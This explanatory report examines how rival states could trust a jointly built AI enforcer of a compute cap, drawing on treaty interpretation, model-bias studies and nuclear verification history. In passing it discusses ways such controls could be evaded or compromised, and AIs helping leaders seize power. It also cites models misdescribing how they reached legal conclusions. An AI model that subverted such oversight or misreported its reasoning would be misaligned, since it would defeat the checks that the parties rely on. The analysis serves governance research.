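# How rival states or firms could trust an AI enforcer they build together

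## What a shared AI enforcer is and what rivals would have to believe about it

A shared AI enforcer is an AI system that rival states or companies would set up together to police an agreement between them. It would detect breaches and block or penalise them without asking the parties for further approval. Nobody has built one. The idea appears mainly in research on how competitors could limit the development of advanced AI, where a violation may be as hard to see as a data centre running a prohibited program.

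Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train an AI model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training is the computation that gives a model its abilities, and the number of operations is a rough guide to how capable the model can become. Both countries fit their AI chips with a common control system, which counts the operations in each training run and shuts down the chips when a run passes the cap. This control system is hypothetical, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a similar cap. In their plan, the United States and China would lead a group of countries in limiting the size of AI training runs, and verification is a key part because the parties do not trust each other.

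Without an enforcer or something like it, a state has little reason to rely on its rival's promise to keep the cap. Suppose each state values the outcomes as follows: 3 if both keep the cap, 1 if both race, 4 if it races while its rival holds back, and 0 if it holds back alone. By breaking the cap, a state gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival keeps it, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival breaks it. Each state does better by breaking the cap whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Signing a treaty doesn't change these values, but an enforcer does, because it removes the outcome worth 4. The values are only illustrative, and a state that expected an open race to end in disaster for everyone might rank the outcomes differently. Wagman (2026) concludes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that holding back makes sense for a state only when it is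 confident enough that something holds its rival back too.

Within a country, courts enforce agreements. Two companies can sign a contract because a judge will make the one that breaks it pay, although a judge can't easily see what either company runs in its data centres. Great powers have no court above them. Ideally, a trusted third party would inspect both sides and share only its findings about compliance, but it is extremely difficult to find or create one that every major power would trust with that authority. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore proposes that security hardware on AI chips do the third party's job.

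### How much power the system holds

Proposals differ most in what the system may do once it has found a breach.

The weakest kind only reports. In the example, it would tell Beijing that an American training run had passed the cap and leave Beijing to decide what to do. It is not strictly an enforcer, but the parties still have to believe its reports. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how such a deal might work if AI chips carried a security processor that could produce checkable claims about what the chip had done. A state that broke the agreed norms, or failed to prove that it had kept them, would face retaliation through ordinary channels, and its rivals would probably stop complying as well. Parties may find a system that only reports easier to accept than one that also punishes. *Commitment and credibility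 in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how future AI systems could bind themselves to promises, argues that a party need only expect to gain from being able to make believable promises, and need not like any particular system of punishments.

A stronger system applies fixed rules automatically. In Aarne and Petrie's version, chips would halt any training run above a threshold unless the model had passed certain safety checks, and the chips would accept new rules only with cryptographic signatures from all or most of the participants. A government that changed its mind could not free its chips from the rules on its own. If it had its own chip factories, it could still leave the agreement by making chips without the device, but that would take time, and the others would see it and could react.

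The same rigidity creates a danger that a reporting system does not have. If one state secretly discovers a flaw that frees many of its chips, it can refuse to sign any change to the rules, and its rivals remain under a cap that no longer applies to it. Aarne and Petrie thought that this possibility alone could make fixed-rule agreements unacceptable to key states. Where reports alone would deal with the risk, they judged the reporting agreement likely to be more stable, since a state that catches its rival cheating can drop its own restraint immediately. They allowed one exception, a breach so fast and decisive that no later response would help. With checks running in near real time, the cheating state would have to finish within perhaps hours, which in April 2025 they did not find particularly plausible.

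The strongest kind of system has discretion. Aarne and Petrie considered a mild form, in which a chip works only while it holds a licence that a government can refuse to renew, so the discretion stays with officials. In the full form, an AI itself would interpret the agreement, decide cases that nobody foresaw and control the means of forcing compliance, which might include weapons. This is attractive because fixed rules have a weakness. To enforce a ban on dangerous computation entirely on the chip, somebody would have to write a program that can tell, from what the chip can observe, whether any computation is dangerous, and often the danger lies in what people later do with the result. A system with judgement could take that into account, but the parties could not check its future judgements before signing.

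Some of the deals under discussion would probably need an enforcer with this much power. In *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, finm (2026) argued that great powers unsure which of them will be stronger after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) should both prefer a promise to share power to gambling on which of them wins, and that such treaties would likely involve monitoring and enforcement by AI. In the discussion, a reader, OscarD, suggested that the two countries build one superintelligence together, each with some influence over its decisions, which would also solve the enforcement problem. Another reader, Michael Dickens, replied that states able to cooperate that closely should agree not to build a superintelligence until there is broad consensus on how to make one safely.

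### What each party has to believe

Before a party relies on any of these systems, it has to believe that the system is neutral, uncompromised and correctly specified. A system is neutral if nothing in its design or learned behaviour favours the other side. It is uncompromised if it is still the system the parties agreed on, and nobody has altered it, broken into it or replaced it. It is correctly specified if its specification, the precise statement of what it must do, must not do and may decide for itself, matches what the parties meant.

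Any one of these beliefs can be false while the other two are true.

An enforcer can fail to be neutral even if its written rules are fair and reflect what both governments wanted, and nobody has touched the system since its installation. For example, it might include a trained model that estimates from power use and network traffic whether a group of chips is training a new model or just answering users' questions. If engineers trained this model mostly on records from American data centres, it could recognise ordinary American work but keep mistaking unfamiliar Chinese installations for forbidden training runs. The enforcer would then favour the American side, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the engineers intended this.

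A system can be compromised even if every line of its code is fair. If a technician in one country copies the secret key that the chips use to sign their operation counts, that country can from then on report any count it likes.

A specification can be faulty even if nobody meant it to be. For example, if the text caps the operations in each training run, a laboratory can train a model to just under the limit, save it, and begin a new run from the saved copy. The system still counts correctly, treats both countries alike and has not been tampered with, but the cap no longer limits the total computation used to train a model.

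Evidence for one of these beliefs does little to support the others. Taking a chip apart may confirm that it matches the drawings, but it will not reveal a loophole in the treaty text, and a legal review that finds the loophole will not show whether a key has been stolen. Both sides also have to hold all three beliefs about the same system at once, and a feature that reassures one side may alarm the other.

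### The fear of being cheated and the fear of being controlled

Each party to the cap has to worry that the enforcer will miss its rival's cheating, and also that the enforcer will leak the party's own secrets, accuse it falsely or switch off its computers on the rival's command.

Nuclear arms control specialists faced the same two fears when they designed instruments for inspecting warheads, and their vocabulary fits the AI case well. They call the inspected party the host and the inspecting party the monitor. In authentication, the monitor checks that a device's reports are true and untampered, which addresses the fear of being cheated. In certification, the host checks that the device reveals or does nothing beyond what the parties agreed, which addresses the fear of being controlled.

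In a reciprocal deal, each state is both host and monitor. At a data centre in Texas, the United States is the host, and China, as monitor, needs to authenticate the device that reports "below the cap". The Americans need to certify that the device does not send the contents of their models to Beijing and that nobody in Beijing can use it to stop the machines at will. At a data centre in Guizhou, the roles are reversed.

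Measures that help with authentication tend to hurt certification. China would trust the reports from Texas more if it could bring its own device, open it at any time and receive detailed logs. Each of these would give the Americans more to fear, because a Chinese-built device could hide a transmitter and detailed logs could reveal how American laboratories train their models. If the Americans supply the device instead, the Chinese have to wonder what it was built to miss. Neither side wants the other to be the last one alone with the device, because whoever was could have changed it.

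The power to enforce makes both checks more demanding. A bad enforcer can stop a country's data centres, possibly in the middle of a crisis, whereas a bad reporting device can only give false reports or leak information. Aarne and Petrie met this problem when they considered letting each bloc build the protective hardware for the other bloc's chips. They thought the idea was promising for the tamper-resistant casing but probably unworkable for the processor that controls the chip, since a deliberate flaw there might let the builder restrict its rival's chips in unexpected ways. The monitor must also be confident about how the device will respond to a breach that has not happened yet.

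### Deals that AI systems would construct

In the schemes described so far, people design the enforcer, but a more radical and openly speculative proposal gives most of that work to AI systems.

The argument starts from the theory of war. The political scientist James Fearon argued that because fighting is costly, there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer to war. They still fight, partly because each hides or misstates what it knows about its own strength, and partly because neither can bind itself to keep the settlement. The second problem is acute when one side is rising, because its promises won't bind it once it is stronger, and its declining rival may choose to fight while it still can. This is called the Thucydides trap, after the historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. An enforcer that could receive secrets safely and punish defection would remove both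 obstacles. States have set up similar enforcers over themselves before. The American states gave a federal government control of armed force, and the members of the European Union gave up some sovereignty in return for common enforcement, but rival great powers have never done so. The argument is that a powerful AI might be able to guarantee that it will follow a given set of rules indefinitely, which no institution staffed by people can do.

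For the proposal to work, the AIs on each side must be able to construct the deal and the humans must trust the AIs, but no human has to follow the details. The AIs might jointly train a successor to act as the enforcer, or they might inspect each other's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. The parties could also keep a system's weights in joint custody, so that neither could run or change it alone. According to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, building jointly helps because when several systems of similar ability construct an arbitrator together, each can be fairly confident that no single one of the others has secretly biased it.

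The proposal lists several ways its argument could fail. Governments might not let their AIs bargain, though leaders could still do the negotiating themselves or use other systems, unless the country had already made itself unable to make deals. Opposed goals are a smaller obstacle than they seem, because two parties who want the same indivisible prize can both do better with a lottery, weighted by their strength, than with a destructive fight. That reasoning fails if each side values the other's losses for their own sake, because the damage from a war is then no longer a loss to both. Getting reliable information is a harder problem. Inspecting a model's weights does not by itself show how the model will behave, one side could subtly sabotage the joint successor during training, and every method of checking must itself be checked. The proposal answers that a deal needs only enough verification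 to be better than the alternative, but it does not settle how much that is. Building and verifying deals might also take so long that one side gains a decisive lead first and no longer needs an agreement.

A shared enforcer could do harm even if it worked. The settlement it enforced would serve whoever held power when the parties agreed to it, and AIs loyal to particular leaders rather than to their countries could help those leaders take everything from everyone else and keep it.

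It is also unclear whether greater intelligence would make the checking easy. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, and that researchers have had little success even with a worm that has 302 neurons, despite years of effort. Similarly, an arbitrator far more capable than the systems it judged might still have to infer their honesty from their origins, their history and small inconsistencies in their behaviour, and running it could cost more than the deals were worth.

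The case for human trust is weaker. The argument is that by the time such deals are possible, leaders will already depend on AI to run their armies and economies, and those systems will explain why the deal is good. But leaders trust those systems because the systems serve them, while the enforcer must serve neither side. If a leader's own AI vouches for the enforcer, the leader is relying on that AI's judgement of something the rival helped to make.

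### What governments had agreed by December 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of this creates a joint enforcer or opens negotiations on one.

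The military understanding is vague, and Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. Specialists in both countries expect slow progress. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) thought binding agreements "with real teeth" were probably impossible for now, and recommended that each country improve its own safety practices and keep the other informed. In Beijing, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, listed verification difficulties and a persistent lack of strategic trust among the obstacles to cooperation on AI and nuclear weapons. The most recent joint work by Chinese and Western researchers, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), covers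 verification methods at varying stages of maturity and calls for more research and testing before the two countries can settle on arrangements both would accept.

Bessent also said that AI should not be autonomous for major military actions. Taken literally, that would rule out an AI enforcer with discretion over weapons, but not a system that reports breaches of a training cap or, on most readings, one that switches off the chips.

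## Agreeing on rules that are neutral and say what the parties meant

In a treaty between the United States and China, the training cap might read "Neither party shall conduct a training run of more than 10^25 operations." The wording applies equally to both countries, but engineers can't build an enforcer from it until somebody decides what counts as a training run, how to count its operations, what kind of limit to set, what the enforcer does when a run exceeds it, and how a country can contest the finding. These decisions go into the specification, and any of them can favor one side even if the treaty's wording stays the same.

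### From a treaty clause to a machine test

The parties first have to define what counts as training. Laboratories train a model in stages. A long initial run on a huge amount of text gives it general abilities, and later rounds adjust how it behaves and improve particular skills. Often an older model writes examples for the new one to learn from. If the definition covers only the initial run, it favours the country whose laboratories get more out of the later stages. If writing the examples doesn't count, a country that already has a strong model can use it to write them without using any of its training allowance.

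The definition must also specify which chips are covered. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers only AI accelerators, which are chips made specially for AI, and leaves consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors to later research. A treaty with the same scope would reward a country that learned to train models on the excluded chips, and a country that cannot buy the best accelerators has the most reason to do this.

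The way operations are measured can also favour one side. Chips could count operations directly, or the enforcer could estimate them by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed and the time they ran. The estimate is easier to check, but chips rarely reach their rated speed in training because they spend part of the time waiting for data. Suppose American data centres reach 40 per cent of the rated speed and Chinese ones, which have slower links between chips, reach 25 per cent. A cap of 10^25 estimated operations would then allow American laboratories 4 × 10^24 useful operations and Chinese ones 2.5 × 10^24, making the American limit 60 per cent higher in practice. The percentages are invented, but any gap between them would give one side a higher limit.

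Koopmanschap and Barten note that negotiators can set the limit as either a total number of operations or a processing speed. A limit on speed is simpler to verify, because inspectors can count the chips in a building without knowing what the chips are computing. But it would most burden a country that needs large data centres to serve customers.

The level of the cap also affects how easily violations can be detected. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its rated speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10,000 of them would reach the cap of 10^25 operations in 29 days, and a hidden site with 1,000 would reach it in less than ten months. The treaty therefore depends partly on building permits, company documents and whistleblowers to expose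 small sites, and would depend on them more if the cap were lower. These sources work better in an open country than in a secretive one.

Suppose the enforcer cuts power to a whole site when it finds a breach there. If China keeps its chips at five large sites and the United States at fifty small ones, China would lose a fifth of its capacity in one shutdown, while the United States would lose a fiftieth.

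The accused country's appeal takes 60 days. If the chips may run during the appeal, a guilty country has time to finish the forbidden run twice, but if they must stay off, an innocent country loses two months of work. The same procedure applies to both countries, but a rule that keeps the chips off is worse for whichever country the enforcer accuses more often.

### Three meanings of neutral

Negotiators who call a rule neutral may mean that both countries have the same rule, that the rule affects both equally, or that the enforcer treats doubtful cases the same way whichever country is involved. The cap of 10^25 is the same rule for both countries, but it can affect them unequally at every step from definition to appeal.

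Rules may have to differ between countries to affect them equally. In the measurement example, negotiators could correct the estimate separately for each country's data centres. Each correction would require information that the countries would rather keep secret, and would give them something else to bargain over. A treaty that gives a rival a larger number may also be hard for a government to defend at home.

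Equal treatment of doubtful cases can mean that the enforcer has the same error rates in each country or that its alarms are equally reliable in each, and it may be unable to achieve both. Suppose two countries each carry out 1,000 training runs a year, and in both the enforcer catches 90 per cent of forbidden runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of lawful ones. If the first country breaks the rule ten times, the enforcer will raise about 19 alarms against it, 9 of them correct. If the second breaks it once, the enforcer will raise about 11, and on average fewer than one will be correct. An alarm is therefore right about half the time in the first country and one time in twelve in the second.

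If the enforcer acts on every alarm, it will be wrong nearly every time it stops a run in the more law-abiding country. If it requires stronger evidence there, it will miss more of that country's forbidden runs, and the rival will call this bias. The enforcer can't have the same error rates in both countries and also make its alarms equally reliable in both, unless the countries break the rules equally often or the enforcer makes no mistakes. The parties have to choose which kind of equality they want before either knows how often the other will cheat.

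### Cases that no text covers

Better drafting would remove some of these problems, but arguably not all of them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares the objectives people give to AI systems with contracts. Economists have long held that no contract covers every contingency, because the parties can't foresee everything, detailed drafting is expensive, and some of what matters can't be proved to a court. Contracts between people work anyway because courts and shared customs fill the gaps. A worker told to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way even if nobody mentioned it, but a robot rewarded only for delivering boxes has no reason to. An AI enforcer would have the same difficulty as the robot, and its two rival employers may also disagree about what common sense requires.

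The parties could keep the rules narrow, so that the enforcer decides only whether a count has passed a limit and diplomats handle everything else. This leaves little to interpret, but a laboratory could still get around the limit by restarting from a saved model. Negotiators could close such gaps with a much longer treaty, since an AI can read and draw on thousands of pages. But a longer treaty has more clauses that can conflict, and governments sometimes sign short, vague agreements because they can't agree on anything more precise.

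Another option is to send hard cases to people. That works if the decision can wait and the parties have settled what the chips do in the meantime. The parties can also agree in advance on which sources to use when a meaning is in doubt, such as definitions, earlier rulings and the record of the negotiations.

Those sources did not settle the dispute over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to limit defences against long-range missiles. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying such defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Article II defined a defensive system as one to counter strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In a separate agreed statement, the two countries committed to discussing specific limits if anyone created systems based on "other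 physical principles", which would include lasers.

In October 1985 the Reagan administration, which was pursuing defences in space, announced a "broad" reading. Under this reading, the definition covered only the kinds of components that existed in 1972, so either country could develop and test lasers in space and needed to discuss only their deployment. The Soviet government held to the "narrow" reading, in which "currently" introduced examples and the ban also covered lasers. The American negotiators disagreed with each other. Gerard Smith, who had led the delegation, defended the narrow reading, while Paul Nitze, a member, came to support the broad one.

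Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, concluded from the negotiating record that the Soviets had never bound themselves to the narrow reading. Senator Sam Nunn reached the opposite conclusion from the same record in 1987. The administration maintained that the broad reading was legally correct but kept its tests within the narrow one as a matter of policy, and the Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993. People could leave the question open for those eight years, but an automatic enforcer would have had to allow or block the first test of a space laser, and either decision would have imposed one signatory's reading of the treaty on the other.

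### Treaty-Following AI

The article *Treaty-Following AI* makes the most detailed proposal for having AI systems interpret a treaty. It describes how states could bind their AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. A treaty-following agent obeys its government's instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. Each state restrains its own agents instead of sharing an enforcer with its rivals, but the central problem is the same, because a rival still has to trust a model's decision about what the treaty forbids.

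Suppose an official tells such an agent to schedule a run of 9 × 10^24 operations, starting from a model that has already taken 8 × 10^24 to train. Under the article's procedure, the agent would first notice that the cap might apply. It would then set out the possible readings, which are that each run counts separately or that the two together breach the cap. If the text didn't settle the matter, the agent could turn to other rules of international law or to the rulings of an arbitral body, and rank the readings. Finally, it would estimate how likely the run was to breach the treaty, compare that with the legal risk the treaty allows, and go ahead or refuse.

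The agent therefore interprets the treaty day to day. By default it would follow the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires giving words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. It would also have to consider what the parties later agreed and how they have applied the treaty. If the meaning were still ambiguous or the result absurd, it could consult the negotiating record.

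These sources have practical weaknesses. Negotiating records are often scattered or closed, and a state could flood the internet with false accounts of how countries have applied the treaty, hoping that models would learn from them. The article suggests that agents rely only on authenticated records. States could also write their own rules of interpretation, with special definitions and a ranking of sources.

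The article proposes that a human court or arbitral panel settle disputes, with rulings the agents would have to follow. The panel could decide hypothetical cases before real ones arose, to give the agents precedents. But the panel might drift away from what the governments intended, until one government withdrew.

A harder problem is that a clause can have several reasonable readings. A neutral judge looks for the best one, while a government's lawyer looks for a defensible one that suits the client. *Treaty-Following AI* predicts that states will want agents with some of the lawyer's loyalty, and suggests that they might accept small differences in interpretation as a normal part of dealing with each other. A shared enforcer can't favor one side in this way because it serves both.

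The parties also can't tell whether the AI judged fairly by reading its explanations. The article recounts experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, in which models correctly described how to establish a rule of customary international law. After pressing the models, the researchers found that they had instead run a general literature search and used sources, such as reports by non-profit groups, that don't count as evidence of what states do. As a fallback, the article proposes testing the agents on many cases until both sides accept the answers, whatever reasoning produced them.

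### How consistently models read legal texts

A model that passes such testing should at least give the same answer when somebody rephrases the question. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes and asked in nine ways whether the policy covered the loss. Some versions reversed the order of "yes" and "no", and others added a negation. Models gave the same answer to all nine versions in only 9 of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute. Some of the negations would confuse people too, but even without the four most troublesome versions, the answers were unanimous in only a third of cases. GPT-4, the strongest model, gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine versions in 68 of the 138 disputes.

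Most of the models were small, and the researchers scored only the first word of each reply, so the models had no room to reason before answering. The figures are therefore a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. But even a slight weakness of this kind would be a risk in an enforcer, because a party that controlled how a case was presented could try different wordings until one worked.

Other results are much better. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, reports an April 2026 lecture in which Eric Posner described a test where judges had to decide which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. Human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had tried on 31 American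 federal judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but a sympathetic portrait of the defendant did not, although it had swayed the human judges a little. Rivals might welcome that rigidity in routine cases but regret it when a case arises that the drafters had not foreseen.

Different models may still disagree, especially about vague rules. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) took 56 rules from the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to shape its model Claude, and had five other models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half the conversations. For a rule requiring answers to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in over 85 per cent.

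The researchers then took the five most divisive rules and told all the models to use a particular method of interpretation, such as reading the words narrowly or following their purpose. Disagreement generally fell, though not every method helped with every rule. This supports writing the method of interpretation into the treaty. It also suggests that an enforcer would find a ban on "dangerous" training much harder to apply than a numerical limit.

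The choice of model can matter more than the facts of the case. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models made 158,388 decisions about whether to advise breaking a contract when a better offer came along and the other party could receive full compensation. All five correctly calculated when a breach would pay, but in the basic version GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9 per cent of cases. Rizner works for a company that sells legal software. His experiment tested advice, not the reading of texts, but two governments that each nominated a competent model could still get opposite verdicts from the same facts and arithmetic. He suggests that parties name a "model of record" in advance.

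*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) proposes similar "Choice of Model" clauses and provides the strongest evidence against the objection from incomplete contracts. Arbel and Hoffman took real contracts, hid a term the parties had negotiated, described a situation in which it would apply, and asked readers to predict the hidden term. Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice the rate of chance, and experienced lawyers were right 59 per cent of the time. Language models given only the rest of the contract were right 88 per cent of the time, and models with different training mostly gave the same answers. The models also did well on more than 100 contracts of other types.

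The rest of an agreement, then, reveals much more about a missing term than legal scholars had assumed. It is less certain that this holds for a treaty on AI. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals usually look. The models were almost perfect on commercially normal terms and right about 60 per cent of the time on unusual ones. A model would have no body of past treaties capping AI training to learn from, and two rivals would probably write unusual terms. Arbel and Hoffman also set aside points on which the parties deliberately disagreed. A model may recover a term that both sides had in mind and failed to write down, but it could not recover a shared position on lasers in 1972 if the Americans and Soviets never had one.

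### Whether models favour their makers' countries

A model can also be consistent and still favour one country. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested for this bias in seven small open models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. They wrote scenarios in which two countries clash, for example when one shoots down the other's aircraft, and filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries. They asked each model which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. They also swapped the order of the names, and kept the 31 scenarios in which answers to the two questions were generally consistent.

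They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model towards its maker's side, which for the Western models meant away from China. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most, from roughly neutral to favouring China at odds of about 18 to 1.

The general pattern is less certain than that one result. Six out of seven could easily be chance (p = 0.125), although a test that accounts for the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032. Qwen was also the only Chinese model to end up clearly favouring China.

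The language of the question sometimes affected the answers as well. France's Mistral favoured France when questioned in French but not in English, though it often failed to answer in the required form, which makes its scores less reliable. Treaties often have equally authoritative versions in several languages, so negotiators would need to check that an enforcer rules the same way in all of them.

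Surveys of general values give different results. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two standard questionnaires on morals and values, then compared their answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese or telling the model to play a Chinese person changed the answers only slightly. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reviews the wider dispute. In one earlier study, 96.3 per cent of models fell in the libertarian-left quarter of a political test, while other researchers found that Chinese models favour centralised government and Western ones favour liberal democracy.

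These findings can all be true, since a model might reflect American views on family and authority and still favor China in a dispute over a downed aircraft. If models share a bias regardless of origin, having an American and a Chinese model check each other's rulings won't reveal it, because both will make the same mistake. None of these studies asked a model to apply an agreed text to evidence of a breach, and a numerical limit leaves less room for bias than a question about who was justified. Rivals would have to run that experiment themselves, swapping the countries' names and changing nothing else.

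### Trusting the mechanism and trusting its purpose

Even if the enforcer passes all these tests, a party still has to trust two separate things, which some writers on verifiable commitments call the kernel and the context. The kernel is the mechanism itself, here the system that counts operations and stops the chips. The context is everything else that must be true for the mechanism's result to show that the parties are keeping the deal.

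Digital currencies have provided an example of each kind of failure. The kernel failed in 2016, when attackers used a flaw in the code of the DAO, an investment fund run by software, to drain about $50 million from it. In 2022 the TerraUSD currency lost its fixed value of one dollar, and it and the currency that supported it lost about $45 billion in value within a week. The code worked as written, but the plan depended on people trusting the currency and failed when they lost that trust.

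For the training cap, engineers can inspect the kernel by testing its counter against runs of known size, and they may even be able to prove mathematically that its code meets the specification. But such a proof can't show that a run below 10^25 operations is safe, that the definition of a run matches what both governments meant, or that every relevant chip has a counter. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands or even millions of chips have no known owner, and faultless counters on every known chip would not record training on those.

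Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found more attention to controlling chips inside monitored facilities than to keeping new chips from escaping the system or finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls.

Negotiators can test one part of the context, the draft specification, before they sign. They could gather records of past training runs from both countries and invent cases designed to exploit the specification. Each side would separately list the cases it thinks the treaty should forbid, and then the machine would apply the specification to all of them. If the two lists differ, the governments have not yet agreed on what the treaty means. If the lists match but the machine's answers differ from them, the specification is at fault.

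## Nuclear measuring instruments that two sides developed or used together

After two governments agree on a specification, someone has to build the machine, and each government has to believe that it carries out the specification and does nothing else. Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on this problem for longer than anyone. From 1997, American and Russian scientists developed an instrument designed to give three yes-or-no results about a sealed container, and in 2009 the Russians demonstrated it to an American audience. It was far simpler than an AI enforcer, since it contained no trained model and could only report results. The work still took more than eleven years and did not settle how a foreign inspector could be sure of those results.

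### Confirming what a sealed container holds

Suppose Russia declares that a container in one of its storage sites holds plutonium from a dismantled warhead. An inspector will want to rule out that it holds something less valuable, such as plutonium from a power reactor, while the weapon material goes into a new warhead. This check is physically easy because plutonium emits neutrons, as well as gamma rays at energies that identify it. By measuring both from outside the container, inspectors can determine how much plutonium is inside and which isotopes (forms of an element with different atomic weights) it consists of.

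The same readings can also reveal how the weapon works. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo report in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* that British scientists measured their own country's warheads and concluded that an expert might reconstruct design information from the raw data. A nuclear-armed state therefore won't show such data to a rival. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it to help other countries obtain nuclear weapons, so it can't show the data to most international inspectors either.

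An information barrier avoids this by releasing only an agreed answer. The detectors and the computer that analyses their signals sit inside a shielded enclosure, which stops radio waves and other signals from carrying data away. The computer compares each result with a threshold, and a lamp outside the enclosure shows green or red. If the threshold is 2 kilograms, the inspector learns whether the container holds more than that, but not whether it holds 2.1 or 4. The barrier also includes procedures, such as rules on who may enter the room and when. Designers use several layers so that one failure does not expose the secret.

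*Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* (MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, 2010) points out that the barrier just as effectively hides anything that could confirm the host's declaration. An inspector who can see a full gamma spectrum may notice that something is wrong with it, but a green lamp looks the same whether the result is true or false. The worst case is a "hidden switch", which *Challenge Measurements for Authentication* (2009) describes as a way for the operator to force the instrument to give a false result. The host could then present a fake, keep the real plutonium, and rely on the barrier to conceal the switch. The American definition of authentication, as given by PNNL, a US national laboratory, therefore includes assurance that the instrument has no hidden features that would let the wrong material pass.

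### The Trilateral Initiative

After the Cold War, the United States and Russia had more weapons plutonium than they needed. In 1996 they began the Trilateral Initiative with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons. The aim was to put the surplus under permanent IAEA monitoring.

Their joint working group decided to let states submit plutonium for inspection in its secret form without having to prove that it came from a warhead, according to Cliff and colleagues. Inspecting only plutonium that its owner had already converted into a form with no secrets would have meant a long and expensive conversion process. Letting inspectors confirm that items were warhead parts, or follow warheads from the moment they left their missiles, seemed to put too many secrets at risk. Under the chosen approach, a green light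 doesn't show that the plutonium was ever inside a weapon, because any plutonium of the right kind and amount would pass.

The group then agreed on three attributes, each of which the instrument would report as a pass or a fail:

- the container holds plutonium;
- the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, which marks the material as weapons-grade;
- the mass of plutonium is above an agreed threshold.

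American experts built a first prototype and demonstrated it at Los Alamos in June 1999, and a second followed a year later outside the Initiative. Both had intermittent faults that appeared when the information barrier was active but not when it was open. The engineers lost much time on these faults because the barrier hid the information they needed to find the cause, according to *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001), a joint paper by American, Russian and IAEA scientists. The paper suggests a display of error codes that only the host could see, with a one-way connection so that the host could not use it to tamper with the instrument.

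Drawing on this experience, the three parties wrote joint requirements for an instrument called the AVNG (Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma Rays). The development contract dates from 30 November 2001 (Razinkov, Livke and colleagues, 2010, *AVNG System Objectives and Concept*). The United States paid VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons institute in the closed city of Sarov, to build it. The Russians relied more on software to control information than American designers had, and they shielded a whole room instead of using metal cabinets as the Americans had (Smith and MacArthur, 2019, *AVNG*).

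### How the AVNG worked

The AVNG had a gamma detector and a neutron counter. The gamma detector could answer the first two questions, because each isotope of plutonium emits gamma rays at its own energies. Answering the third question required both instruments. The neutron counter mainly responds to plutonium-240, whose atoms split on their own and release neutrons in bursts, so the computer needed the isotope ratio from the gamma detector to calculate the total mass from the neutron signal.

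Two of the samples the Russians made for testing show why the neutron signal was not enough. One contained 3.5 kilograms of plutonium, of which 6.6 per cent, or about 230 grams, was plutonium-240. The other contained 1 kilogram, of which 17.2 per cent, or about 170 grams, was plutonium-240. The smaller sample would therefore give off roughly three-quarters as many of these neutrons as the larger one, although it held less than a third as much plutonium.

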